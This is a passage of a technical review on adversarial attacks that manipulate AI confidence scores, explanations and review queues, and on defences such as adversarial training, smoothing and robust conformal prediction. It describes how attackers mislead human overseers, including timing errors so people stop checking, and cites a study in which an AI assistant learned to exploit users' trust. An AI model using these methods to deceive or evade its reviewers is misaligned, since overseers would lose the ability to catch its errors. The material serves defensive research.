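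| Members of the group in the reference data | Right answers in the band | Accuracy | Gap from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 of 30 | 83% | 23 points |
| 2 (both right) | 8 of 12 | 67% | 7 points |
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender fails the audit in the first row and passes in the other two. Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern as they removed more of the chosen group from their reference data. An auditor may not know which group to look for, and the lender has no reason to reveal it. The protocol can also run on reference data that the company chooses, which is more efficient but makes sense only if the auditor trusts the company to include everyone.

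### Testing the reviewers along with the model

A fair test of abstention has to include the people who handle the deferred cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluate an AI system and its human reviewers as one unit. They look for the rule that reaches a target accuracy with the least human review, freeze it, and test it on new cases. In their example, an audit of hospital records, the AI gives a verdict and a stated confidence, and clinicians check some of the verdicts. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 96 reviews a day. An operator who expects an adversary should repeat the final test with altered cases in the queue, because a rule that minimizes review on unaltered cases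 may leave reviewers no spare capacity.

False doubt can also make review cost more than it saves. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculate a break-even price, which is the saving from avoided errors divided by the number of reviews. If each accepted error costs $100, the gate in the thousand-case example saves $8,000 a day by preventing 80 errors. The flood raises the number of reviews from 150 to 400, which lowers the break-even price from $53 per review to $20. If a review costs $30, the gate now loses money, even if the company hires enough people to read everything. A manager who looks only at cost might then remove the gate, and all 100 errors would go through.

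Singh and colleagues also allow for reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewers decide 5% of cases wrongly, they make on average 7.5 errors in a queue of 150 and 20 in a queue of 400, so a longer queue leads to more errors even when reviewers aren't overloaded.

The operator should measure review capacity as the number of cases a day that reviewers can handle while still catching errors, not the number they can close. To find it, the operator can mix cases with known errors into the queue and raise the load in steps, say from 150 to 200, 300 and 400 cases a day, until reviewers start catching a smaller share of those errors. Each step should last weeks, because the cry-wolf effect may take time to appear.

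The operator should also track how many cases arrive and how many contain errors. In the example, the flood raises deferrals from 150 to 400 and lowers the share of errors in the queue from 53% to 20%. If the cases are independent, the normal daily count varies by about 11 either way, so even 50 extra cases would stand out. An opponent who adds a few more each week could avoid attention, as the Germans did when they slowly increased their jamming of British radar. A gradual increase is easier to detect if the operator compares each week with a fixed baseline instead of with the week before.

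Limiting how much of the queue one sender can fill stops the simplest floods, although an opponent with many accounts can get around the limit. Cases above the limit should wait, since approving them unread would reward the sender for flooding. The company should decide before an attack which cases may wait, which it will refuse and which somebody must always read, because a manager with 200 unread cases and angry customers is likely to approve them unread.

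To detect abuse by an operator, a regulator can compare how often the gate defers each group of applicants, how long the reviews take and how often the model's original answer proves right. This requires no access to the model. If the model reports 60% confidence for a group but is right on 19 of 20 deferred applicants, the regulator has reason to investigate. The regulator should also count applicants who give up during the review, because their cases never produce a result.

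## Testing and designing what the human overseer sees

The score, the wording and the explanation on the screen all influence reviewers, even when they have enough time to judge each case on its merits. An opponent who can change the wording or the explanation can therefore change a decision while the score stays accurate. The examples of flooded review queues did not account for this influence.

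### From a number on the screen to a decision

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured how people convert an AI's stated confidence into a belief about its accuracy. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, the AI's answer about which colour was most common, and its confidence score. Participants then judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from the confidence score and the feedback after each of the 50 trials.

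Li and Steyvers describe each person's reading of the score with the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where *c* is the stated confidence, *v* is the accuracy that the person expects, *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly the person responds to the score. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69. Someone with these values reads 90% as about 89%, but reads 50% as 65% and 20% as 41%. Low scores therefore worry such a reader less than they should, although individuals varied widely.

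| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low scores meant right answers | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence scores that were always too high or too low. But 44% of participants shown reversed scores, which the strongest attacks on image models produce, never learned to read them, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Overseers at work seldom find out within a second whether the AI was right, so most will learn more slowly than these participants did.

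An opponent also has no reason to distort every score in the same way. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an AI assistant answered 50 questions about capital cities, and participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. For one group of 25, five of the first 20 answers were confidently worded but wrong. The assistant expressed its confidence accurately for the remaining 30, yet participants made the right choice only 86% of the time. Another group, which saw five hesitant but correct answers instead, recovered to 98%. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a few cases of false confidence can harm decisions even after an opponent has stopped distorting the scores.

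Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied on a plain statement such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on one that began with "I'm certain". Deleting a hedge may therefore help an adversary as much as adding a claim of certainty.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

In an adversarial explanation attack, the attacker changes only the explanation that the overseer reads, not the question, the model or the answer. An intruder could do this by editing the prompt template that a hospital uses for all its explanations, or by rewriting the text before it reaches the screen.

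Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested such attacks on 205 people from a US university and an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 exam questions, each with the AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations for both, using the same set of styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The researchers' measure, the trust miscalibration gap, is

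average trust in wrong answers with adversarial explanations − average trust in right answers with ordinary explanations

A gap near zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones.

In about 65% of cases, participants said the explanation was the main reason for their rating. In those cases, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a gap of 0.06 that could easily be due to chance. This is the study's headline result, and it excludes ratings based mainly on other grounds. When participants relied on their own knowledge, they gave wrong answers an average of 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all ratings, wrong answers averaged about 0.4 points lower than right ones.

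The subject also mattered.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 versus 4.98), but slightly more than right ones on hard questions. Overseers may therefore be easiest to mislead when they most need help.

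The most effective style, which produced a gap of 0.91, looked like expert advice. It used step-by-step reasoning with cited sources and statistics, a neutral tone, and visual emphasis. The evidence is stronger for citations than for tone. Citations raised trust in nearly every subject, and none of the ten least trusted combinations used them. A neutral tone appears in six of the ten most trusted combinations but also in six of the ten least trusted. The exact ranking is unreliable because the study had 126 combinations, with an average of only about 49 ratings of wrong answers each.

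Because the right answers came with the same styles of explanation, the near-equal ratings show that people could not tell right from wrong by reading explanations, but not how much a persuasive style adds to a wrong answer's appeal. Participants also rated their trust instead of making decisions with consequences, and Fan and colleagues did not test doctors, lawyers or other specialists at work. The screen did not show a separate confidence score, so it is unclear whether a low score would have kept people from trusting a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation.

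### Making people distrust a good system

An opponent can also cause a few errors at moments chosen to make people ignore a system that is usually right. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked 225 people to identify birds with help from an AI that was 96% accurate. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and gave a final answer. The researchers altered five of the first 16 images so that the AI got them wrong. For some participants they picked the five at random, and for others they picked images that people find easy. The AI then got all the last ten images right.

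Participants who had seen the AI fail on easy images agreed with it less often on the last ten. An error reduces reliance more when people can recognise it. Both groups saw five errors, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would have noticed no difference between them. But the timing of the errors explained only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Its effect on stated trust was weaker still (p = 0.07), and it had no significant effect on how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's.

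Lu and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that decides when to attack. It estimates a person's hidden level of trust from the advice that the person has accepted or rejected so far. In their simulations, the attacker's payoff was

0.5 × (rejected recommendations) − c × (attacks)

where *c* is the cost of an attack, including the risk of discovery. If *c* is 0.2, an attack pays only when it leads to more than 0.4 extra rejections on average, counting later ones. At moderate costs the algorithm beat simpler strategies such as attacking every time or whenever people were likely to be sure of their own answer. These tests used simulated people, though the researchers based one version on the behaviour of their participants.

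When an opponent tries to get people to accept wrong answers, each error that people notice makes them less likely to accept the next one. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a self-limiting loop. In their simulations, a few well-timed attacks could do more than frequent ones. Such an opponent should therefore let the AI be right until people stop checking. The evidence is thin, partly because research on adversarial examples rarely considers people. Of the 9,275 papers on the topic from 2021 to 2025 that the same paper's literature search found, only nine dealt meaningfully with human factors.

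*Learning to Lie* describes a test in which groups of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant, not knowing that it was working against them. The assistant learned to predict how their trust would change and used these predictions to make the team's decisions worse.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving extra protection to the cases that people find easy, or setting traps among them to detect attackers. An operator can find these cases by checking where reviewers nearly always agree with each other.

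### When the system withholds its doubtful predictions

If wrong predictions mislead people, an operator could hide the doubtful ones. Researchers usually estimate the benefit of doing so by assuming that people then decide as well as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. (Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.)

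The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. After three cases without AI, they saw six with it. One group saw every AI prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold a prediction.

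| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition that the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition that the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians missed 42 out of 100 conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 without AI. They may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

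The study used online cases, and the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no real confidence gate can do. The result still matters for every gate that sends cases to people, because an opponent who creates false doubt may cause missed diagnoses even when reviewers have plenty of time. We can't estimate how many from this study, because nearly all the predictions withheld were wrong, and an opponent would target correct ones. Operators will probably overestimate a gate's benefit if they base the estimate on how well reviewers do without AI.

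### Numbers, words, ranges and colours

No format for showing an AI's confidence is clearly best. In the largest recent comparison, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some people saw confidence as a label, a percentage or a bubble, others saw information about sources or wording that varied in confidence, and some saw no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how accurate the answers seemed, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

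Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Showing uncertainty in more detail can also backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty bar for the whole answer, some saw a figure for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words shaded red. The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The step-by-step figures made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably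 improved accuracy.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that showing the uncertainty in forecasts made users less confident in their decisions, and that their confidence did not indicate how well they did. Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who read why the AI was uncertain and people who read no explanation were equally confident in their decisions on average (5.78 out of 7).

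*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results. In one, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. In another, by Rechkemmer and Yin, observed accuracy affected people's acceptance more than stated confidence did. That finding is a reason to show a plain record next to the score, such as "91 of the last 100 answers with this score were right". The record would also make clear what the percentage means, although a patient adversary can let the record stay good before attacking.

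None of these format comparisons included an adversary. The studies by Zhou and by Li and Steyvers come closest, since they deliberately falsified confidence, but each used only one format. A format that helps people use unmanipulated scores could also make false ones more convincing, and nobody seems to have measured this.

### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

A single score can hide the reason for doubt. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, split a model's prediction into the evidence for it and the evidence against it, and define

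conflict = 2 × (the smaller of the two amounts) / (their sum)

Conflict is 0 when all the evidence points one way and 1 when the two sides balance. In a simple two-class model, confidence depends only on the difference between the sides, so very different cases can have the same confidence score.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Confidence | Conflict | What a display could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
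| 2 | 0 | 88% | 0 | The evidence agrees |
| 6 | 4 | 88% | 0.80 | There is strong evidence on both sides |
| 0.1 | 0 | 52% | 0 | There is hardly any evidence |
| 5.1 | 5.0 | 52% | 0.99 | There is strong evidence on both sides |

An overseer should respond differently to each of the last two rows. More information may settle a case that has hardly any evidence. When strong evidence conflicts, someone has to work out which side to believe, and an adversary may have produced the evidence on one side.

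Opoku and Banahene found that the conflict measure helped predict errors on several of the 22 data sets they used, raising AUROC by as much as 0.14. But in some financial tasks, confident predictions with little conflict were riskier. An operator should therefore check whether high or low conflict indicates greater risk before displaying the measure. The researchers did not test it on human readers.

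Language models often fail to report conflicting evidence even when the operator gives them a label for it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested four AI judges, models that read evidence and rule on whether it supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. The judges gave a definite verdict on 21% to 48% of 150 claims labelled as conflicting, even though their instructions described conflict in detail and included three examples. With neutral instructions, the rate was 59% to 64%. When evidence was insufficient, the rate was 9% to 29%. Xu relied on the data set's labels, which no independent reviewer has confirmed for the conflicting claims.

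Two of the four judges often detected the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu asked each judge in a fresh conversation whether there was material evidence on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with quotations, for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly given a definite verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. They also answered yes for 8% and 12%, respectively, of the claims on which they had correctly given a definite verdict. The other two judges did not answer reliably enough for Xu to draw a conclusion. An operator could ask this question separately and show the answer next to the verdict, which would reveal many hidden conflicts but also raise some false alarms.

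A confidence threshold would not achieve the same thing. In an older panel of three judges, confidence in definite verdicts on conflicting evidence averaged 90%, almost as high as the 93% average for correct definite verdicts. In 13 of the 27 wrong verdicts for which Xu had all three votes, one judge declined to give a definite verdict and was outvoted by the other two. The panel's single answer did not show that dissent, just as the summary of Israel's intelligence review in October 1973 left out the analysts' disagreement.

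### Other design choices

Operators can also show how far a score moves under small, harmless changes to the input. A display might read "91%, but 58% to 93% when we reword the question". Opoku and Banahene calculate a similar measure of stability. With this information, an overseer would see that a score is fragile, whatever the cause, but there is little evidence on how people would use it.

The evidence on asking for readers' judgment before showing them the AI's answer is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many participants were rejecting good advice. Each extra point of confidence in their own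 answer cut the odds of accepting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Asking first probably protects confident experts against false confidence. It may also help against an opponent who plants errors in easy cases, because readers who have just committed to the right answer will notice them.

An interface can also adapt to how much the reader trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% when people saw arguments against the AI's answer while their trust was high and arguments for it while their trust was low. Slowing people down reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. An adversary who controlled such an interface could swap the two kinds of argument.

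Protecting the display from rewriting is mainly an engineering task. The screen should take the score directly from the software that calculates it, so that a language model cannot write its own percentage there. A digital signature, which reveals whether a message has changed since it was signed, can expose tampering on the way to the screen but not a poisoned prompt template, because the system will sign whatever the model writes. Fan and colleagues therefore propose fixed templates for explanations, and software that looks up every citation and statistic and marks those it cannot verify. Their proposal addresses the most persuasive element in their experiment, but they have not tested it.

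### A display test with falsified scores

To find out whether a display protects its readers, an operator has to show them false scores.

1. Collect past cases with known answers and keep the usual share of errors. Run them in a copy of the system, where no decision has real consequences. Recruit people who do the job, and get their consent to a study in which some of the information will be false.
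2. Randomly assign readers to the old display or the new one. Within each group, show some readers true scores, some no AI at all, some raised scores on wrong answers and some lowered scores on right answers.
3. Add a version with true scores and persuasive explanations for wrong answers, and another in which the system withholds its doubtful answers.
4. Place the false scores early for some readers and after a long honest run for others. Include cases that readers find easy.
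5. Give feedback as late as it arrives in real work.
6. Record decisions, time taken, outside checks and any reports that something looks wrong. Ratings of trust are not a substitute for decisions.
7. Count accepted errors and rejected right answers separately, and do the same for missed problems and false alarms.

Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of wrong answers that readers accept. With the usual statistical settings, each group needs about 290 decisions on wrong answers, or 15 readers who each see 20 wrong answers. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, and even a small correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the number of readers, to 29. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each reader has to read 200 cases to see 20 wrong answers.

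The better display may depend on how often someone tampers with it. Take these hypothetical results.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted with true scores | Wrong answers accepted with raised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage only | 20% | 60% |
| Percentage and evidence on both sides | 24% | 35% |

If an opponent raises the scores of a share *s* of the wrong answers, readers accept 20 + 40*s* percent of all wrong answers with the plain display and 24 + 11*s* percent with the fuller one. The fuller display is better once *s* exceeds 4/29, or about 14%, but a test using only honest scores would have favoured the plain one.

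At the end of a test, the operator should tell the reviewers which scores were false and give them a run of cases with unaltered scores. Zhou's participants were still making worse decisions 30 questions after the last planted error, and reviewers should not return to real work in that state.

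## Hardening the score and bounding how far it can move

Even a well-designed display can't stop an adversary from changing the score before it appears. Operators can also harden the score itself. The available defences differ most in what they guarantee.

| Defence | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None, though known attacks usually move the score less | The attack resembles those used in training |
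| Smoothing | One case's score stays within a known range | The change to the input stays below a set size |
| Certified calibration | The calibration error over many cases stays below a known figure | The same size limit, and no answers change |
| Robust conformal prediction | The right answer stays on the list at a stated rate | The same size limit, on cases that the attacker did not pick |
| Online abstention | The error rate among answered questions approaches a target | The attacker may pick the questions, but the feedback has to be honest |

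### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while it is still learning. They look for the settings θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |d| ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its right answer, *d* is a change within the perturbation budget ε, and the loss is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For each image, the software finds the change that raises the loss the most (the max), then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the changed image (the min). It repeats both steps many times.

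Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks meant to cause wrong answers, but *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) argues that it protects confidence scores too. With two classes, an attacker must push an image to the decision boundary whether the goal is a wrong answer or as much doubt as possible, and adversarial training makes that harder.

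Their argument about false confidence is that the training makes models underconfident. Suppose an answer has a probability *z* of being right, and an attack can move the model's score by β. In the ideal two-class case, training settles on a score of

z − β(2z − 1)

If *z* is 90% and β is 10 points, the score is 82%. An attack that adds 10 points brings it to 92%, only 2 points above *z*. The proof covers only the two-class case and assumes that training reaches its ideal end point.

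Ledda and colleagues then attacked 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Most were underconfident beforehand. Attacks that create false confidence made half of the eight ImageNet models overconfident, but only a few of the 15 models for small photographs. In the worst case, average confidence went from 1 point above accuracy to 28 points above it.

Models that resisted attacks meant to cause wrong answers did not always resist attacks meant to cause false confidence. In one test, the researchers mixed familiar images with unfamiliar ones and tried to make the models confident about the unfamiliar ones. Before the attack, six models told the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Afterward, five fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, and the sixth fell to 0.35, although its leaderboard rank was unremarkable. The model that seemed most robust may have done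 well only because the attacks could not use its gradients, so the researchers marked its result as unreliable.

### Why the calibration-attack papers disagree

Obadinma and colleagues are less optimistic about adversarial training. They tested defences against their combined attack, which pushes confidence in both directions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet50 under this attack.

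| Defence | Photographs, 100 classes | Photographs, 101 classes | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Compression scaling | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Ordinary adversarial training did better on all three datasets than training on the calibration attacks, which suggests that operators may not need a special method. But on the first dataset, ordinary adversarial training left an expected calibration error of 0.43 and cut accuracy from 88% to 79%.

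Compression scaling, which has the lowest errors in the table, squeezes low scores into a higher and narrower range after the model produces them. This lowers ECE because most answers in these tests are right, so higher scores are usually justified. But the method appears to keep the scores in the same order, so like other recalibration it can't fix ranking errors. If the operator leaves the gate's threshold unchanged, more doubtful answers will pass.

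The two groups of researchers also judge underconfidence differently. Three leaderboard models that Obadinma and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error of only 0.21 to 0.25 under attack, but it was already 0.14 to 0.19 without one. Obadinma's group therefore considers such models unsuitable wherever calibration matters, whereas Ledda's group sees underconfidence as a buffer against attack. An operator could recalibrate an underconfident model, but spreading its scores back out would also let an attacker move them further, so the operator should run the attack test after recalibrating.

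In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off on ImageNet. The worst of their four answer-preserving attacks raised the ECE of an ordinary ResNet50 from 0.04 to 0.47, but that of an adversarially trained one only from 0.09 to 0.14. For an operator who expects such attacks, adversarial training is probably worth the higher initial ECE.

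### How random noise bounds a score

Such tests cover only the attacks someone has tried. A certificate is a mathematical bound on how far a score or an error rate can move under any attack of a stated kind. The certifiers that Lorenz and colleagues attacked offer a similar guarantee for answers, but an answer that fails their check may still be safe.

Some certificates come from tracing the network's arithmetic step by step, which usually works only for small models of known design. Randomised smoothing also works for large ones. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and averages the scores. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the new noisy copies look much like the old ones, so the average can't move far. The bound applies only to the averaged score, so the operator has to use that score instead of the model's usual one.

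If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has a length of at most *R*, an averaged score *s* stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For a score of 90% and a σ of 0.5, the formula gives these limits.

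| Largest change *R* | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 84% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 24% | Over 99.9% |

At *R* = 0.14, no attacker can raise this score above a 95% threshold. But an operator has to raise the threshold to 97.3% to ensure that every accepted image would have scored at least 95% without an attack. The gate will then also defer unattacked images that score between 95% and 97.3%, which takes up more of the reviewers' time.

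These changes are also very small. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every value by one brightness level out of 255 gives a change of length 1.5, and shifting by 8 levels, the maximum allowed in many of the image attacks, gives about 12. No row of the table covers either shift. More noise would tighten the limits, but it would also make the images harder for the model to recognise.

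Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran the model 2,000 times per image and could certify the answers for 70% of ImageNet pictures against changes of length up to 0.14. The answers for 56% were both certified and right. They propose a check that needs only 51 runs, 50 to choose the answer and one to certify it, and that approves 56% of pictures. Its guarantee holds only on average. The operator sets a limit, 5% in their test, on the share of all inputs that the check approves after an attack has changed the answer. At 1,000 cases a day, this limit allows up to 50 such approvals, which may be enough for an opponent who cares about only a few cases.

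### From single scores to a worst-case calibration error

Limiting how far an attacker can move each score does not directly limit the calibration error of the whole system. Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker may target that error to disable the system, because operators in safety-critical fields monitor calibration and may withdraw a model when its calibration looks abnormal.

The method starts from cases where smoothing guarantees that the answer cannot change and that the confidence score must stay between two limits. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is worst when the attacker moves the confidence in every right answer to its lower limit and the confidence in every wrong answer to its upper limit.

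ECE is harder to bound because errors in the same confidence band can cancel out. For example, if the bands are 60–80% and 80–100%, a right answer whose score can range from 60% to 85% could fall in either band, while a wrong answer whose score can range from 60% to 75% stays in the lower one.

- If the attacker lowers the right answer to 60% and raises the wrong one to 75%, both fall in the lower band. Average confidence is 67.5% and accuracy is 50%, so ECE is 0.175.
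- If the attacker instead raises the right answer to 80%, each answer has a band to itself. The gaps are 20 and 75 points, and ECE is 0.475.

The second attack gives the right answer a better score but makes the system look far worse. Finding the worst case requires choosing a band and a score for every answer at once. Emde and colleagues do this with a solver that finds good solutions but may miss the best one, so the true worst case can be higher than the figure it returns. That figure is therefore an estimate, whereas their bound on the Brier score is a strict certificate.

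The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The last column is for models with extra training on calibration attacks, and shows the better of two versions for each row.

| Largest change | Answers provably right | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
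| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Shifting every value in such a picture by one brightness level is a change of length 0.22, slightly more than in the second row. Even at that size, the system's ECE could be 0.28 without any answer changing. The extra training helped noticeably only against larger changes, and on ImageNet it made a difference of just 1% to 2%.

### Three terms for each confidence band

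Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a simpler bound for medical image classifiers, which needs no retraining and no noise. For each confidence band, they add three terms:

worst gap ≤ measured gap + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L × R

The first term is the gap between confidence and accuracy on test cases. The second allows for sampling error, where *m* is the number of cases in the band and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. In the third, *L* is the sensitivity, or how fast the score changes as the image changes, and *R* is again the size of the attacker's change. The software estimates *L* by calculating the gradient of the score at each image in the band and taking the steepest.

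Suppose a hospital's classifier has an average score of 90% in one band but is right 85% of the time, so the measured gap is 0.05. The band contains 200 cases, which at the 95% level gives a sampling term of 0.096. With a sensitivity of 1.5 and a change of length 0.1, the third term is 0.15. The bound is

0.05 + 0.096 + 1.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.30

so answers that show 90% may be right only 60% of the time. The hospital can tighten the bound to 0.23 by collecting 2,000 labelled cases instead of 200, or to 0.22 by using a model that is half as sensitive.

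Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical datasets, with five kinds of altered image and a length of 0.1. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the earlier ones, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the confidence bands. Simpler methods used the calibration error measured on altered images as the bound, which held in fewer than half of the bands. On the other three datasets, the new bound often held in 60% or more of the bands for vision transformers, a newer type of network, but in as few as 23% for the older ResNet18.

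The high success rate on familiar data is less impressive because the bounds are loose. They were typically 0.3 to 0.6 away from the measured calibration error. A band with a measured error of 0.05 might therefore have a bound of 0.5, which is hard to exceed.

The bound is also only approximate, because a gradient measures how fast the score changes at one point, and the score may change much faster nearby. In a two-class softmax model, a logit gap of 7 gives a score of 99.9%, where the slope is close to zero. Based on that slope, narrowing the gap by 4 should lower the score by about 0.4 points, but it actually lowers it by 4.7. The method can therefore most underestimate how far an adversary can move the score when the score is high.

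Another weakness is that the second term covers bad luck in choosing the test cases, but not answers that an attack changes. If an attacker turns 40 of the band's 200 answers from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 20 points, but the term allows for a drop of less than 10 points. The bound suits answer-preserving attacks better because they don't change accuracy.

### Keeping the right answer on the list

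Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers with a guaranteed chance, such as 90%, of containing the right one, but the guarantee fails when an opponent alters the inputs. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that even imperceptible changes to images can drastically reduce how often the list contains the right answer. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by adding every answer that might have been on the list before the attack.

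*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives the usual reasoning. The ordinary list for the unaltered image contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. If an answer's score on that image passed the cut-off, the highest score it could have had before the attack must also pass. The robust list for the altered image therefore includes everything on the ordinary list, so it contains the right answer at least as often.

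Making the list robust makes it longer. Suppose a system gives five diagnoses smoothed scores of 55%, 18%, 15%, 8% and 4%, and the ordinary cut-off is 20%. The robust lists below use the same noise as before (σ = 0.5).

| Largest change allowed for | Effective cut-off | Diagnoses on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1 |
| 0.14 | 13% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 5 |

The doctor now sees three possible diagnoses, or all five, even though nobody has attacked this image. If the hospital's gate accepts only lists with a single diagnosis, the case goes to a reviewer. The defender's precautions have created false doubt, so an opponent who wants delay gets some without attacking. The opponent can lengthen the list further by evening out the scores, because the guarantee limits how often the list omits the right diagnosis, not how many wrong ones it includes.

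Several papers try to reduce this burden. The one-sample method needs one noisy copy of each input instead of many, but the system has to draw new noise each time, because an attacker who faces fixed noise can break the guarantee. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration cases before choosing the cut-off. They find that a suitable attack strength keeps the rate near its target across a range of later attacks, and that adversarial training shortens the lists.

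*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes another option, keeping the short lists and calculating how far their success rate could fall. This requires networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change with the input, and the calculation covers every attack size at once. A short list with a known worst case may be more useful to a doctor than a list of every diagnosis.

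*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proposes a way for network intrusion detectors to get an exact guarantee instead of a bound. The detector calculates the score from a representation of the traffic that stays the same when the attacker makes any change from a defined set. The method requires knowing what the attacker can change, and a score that ignores those features also loses whatever information they held.

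### When the opponent picks the questions

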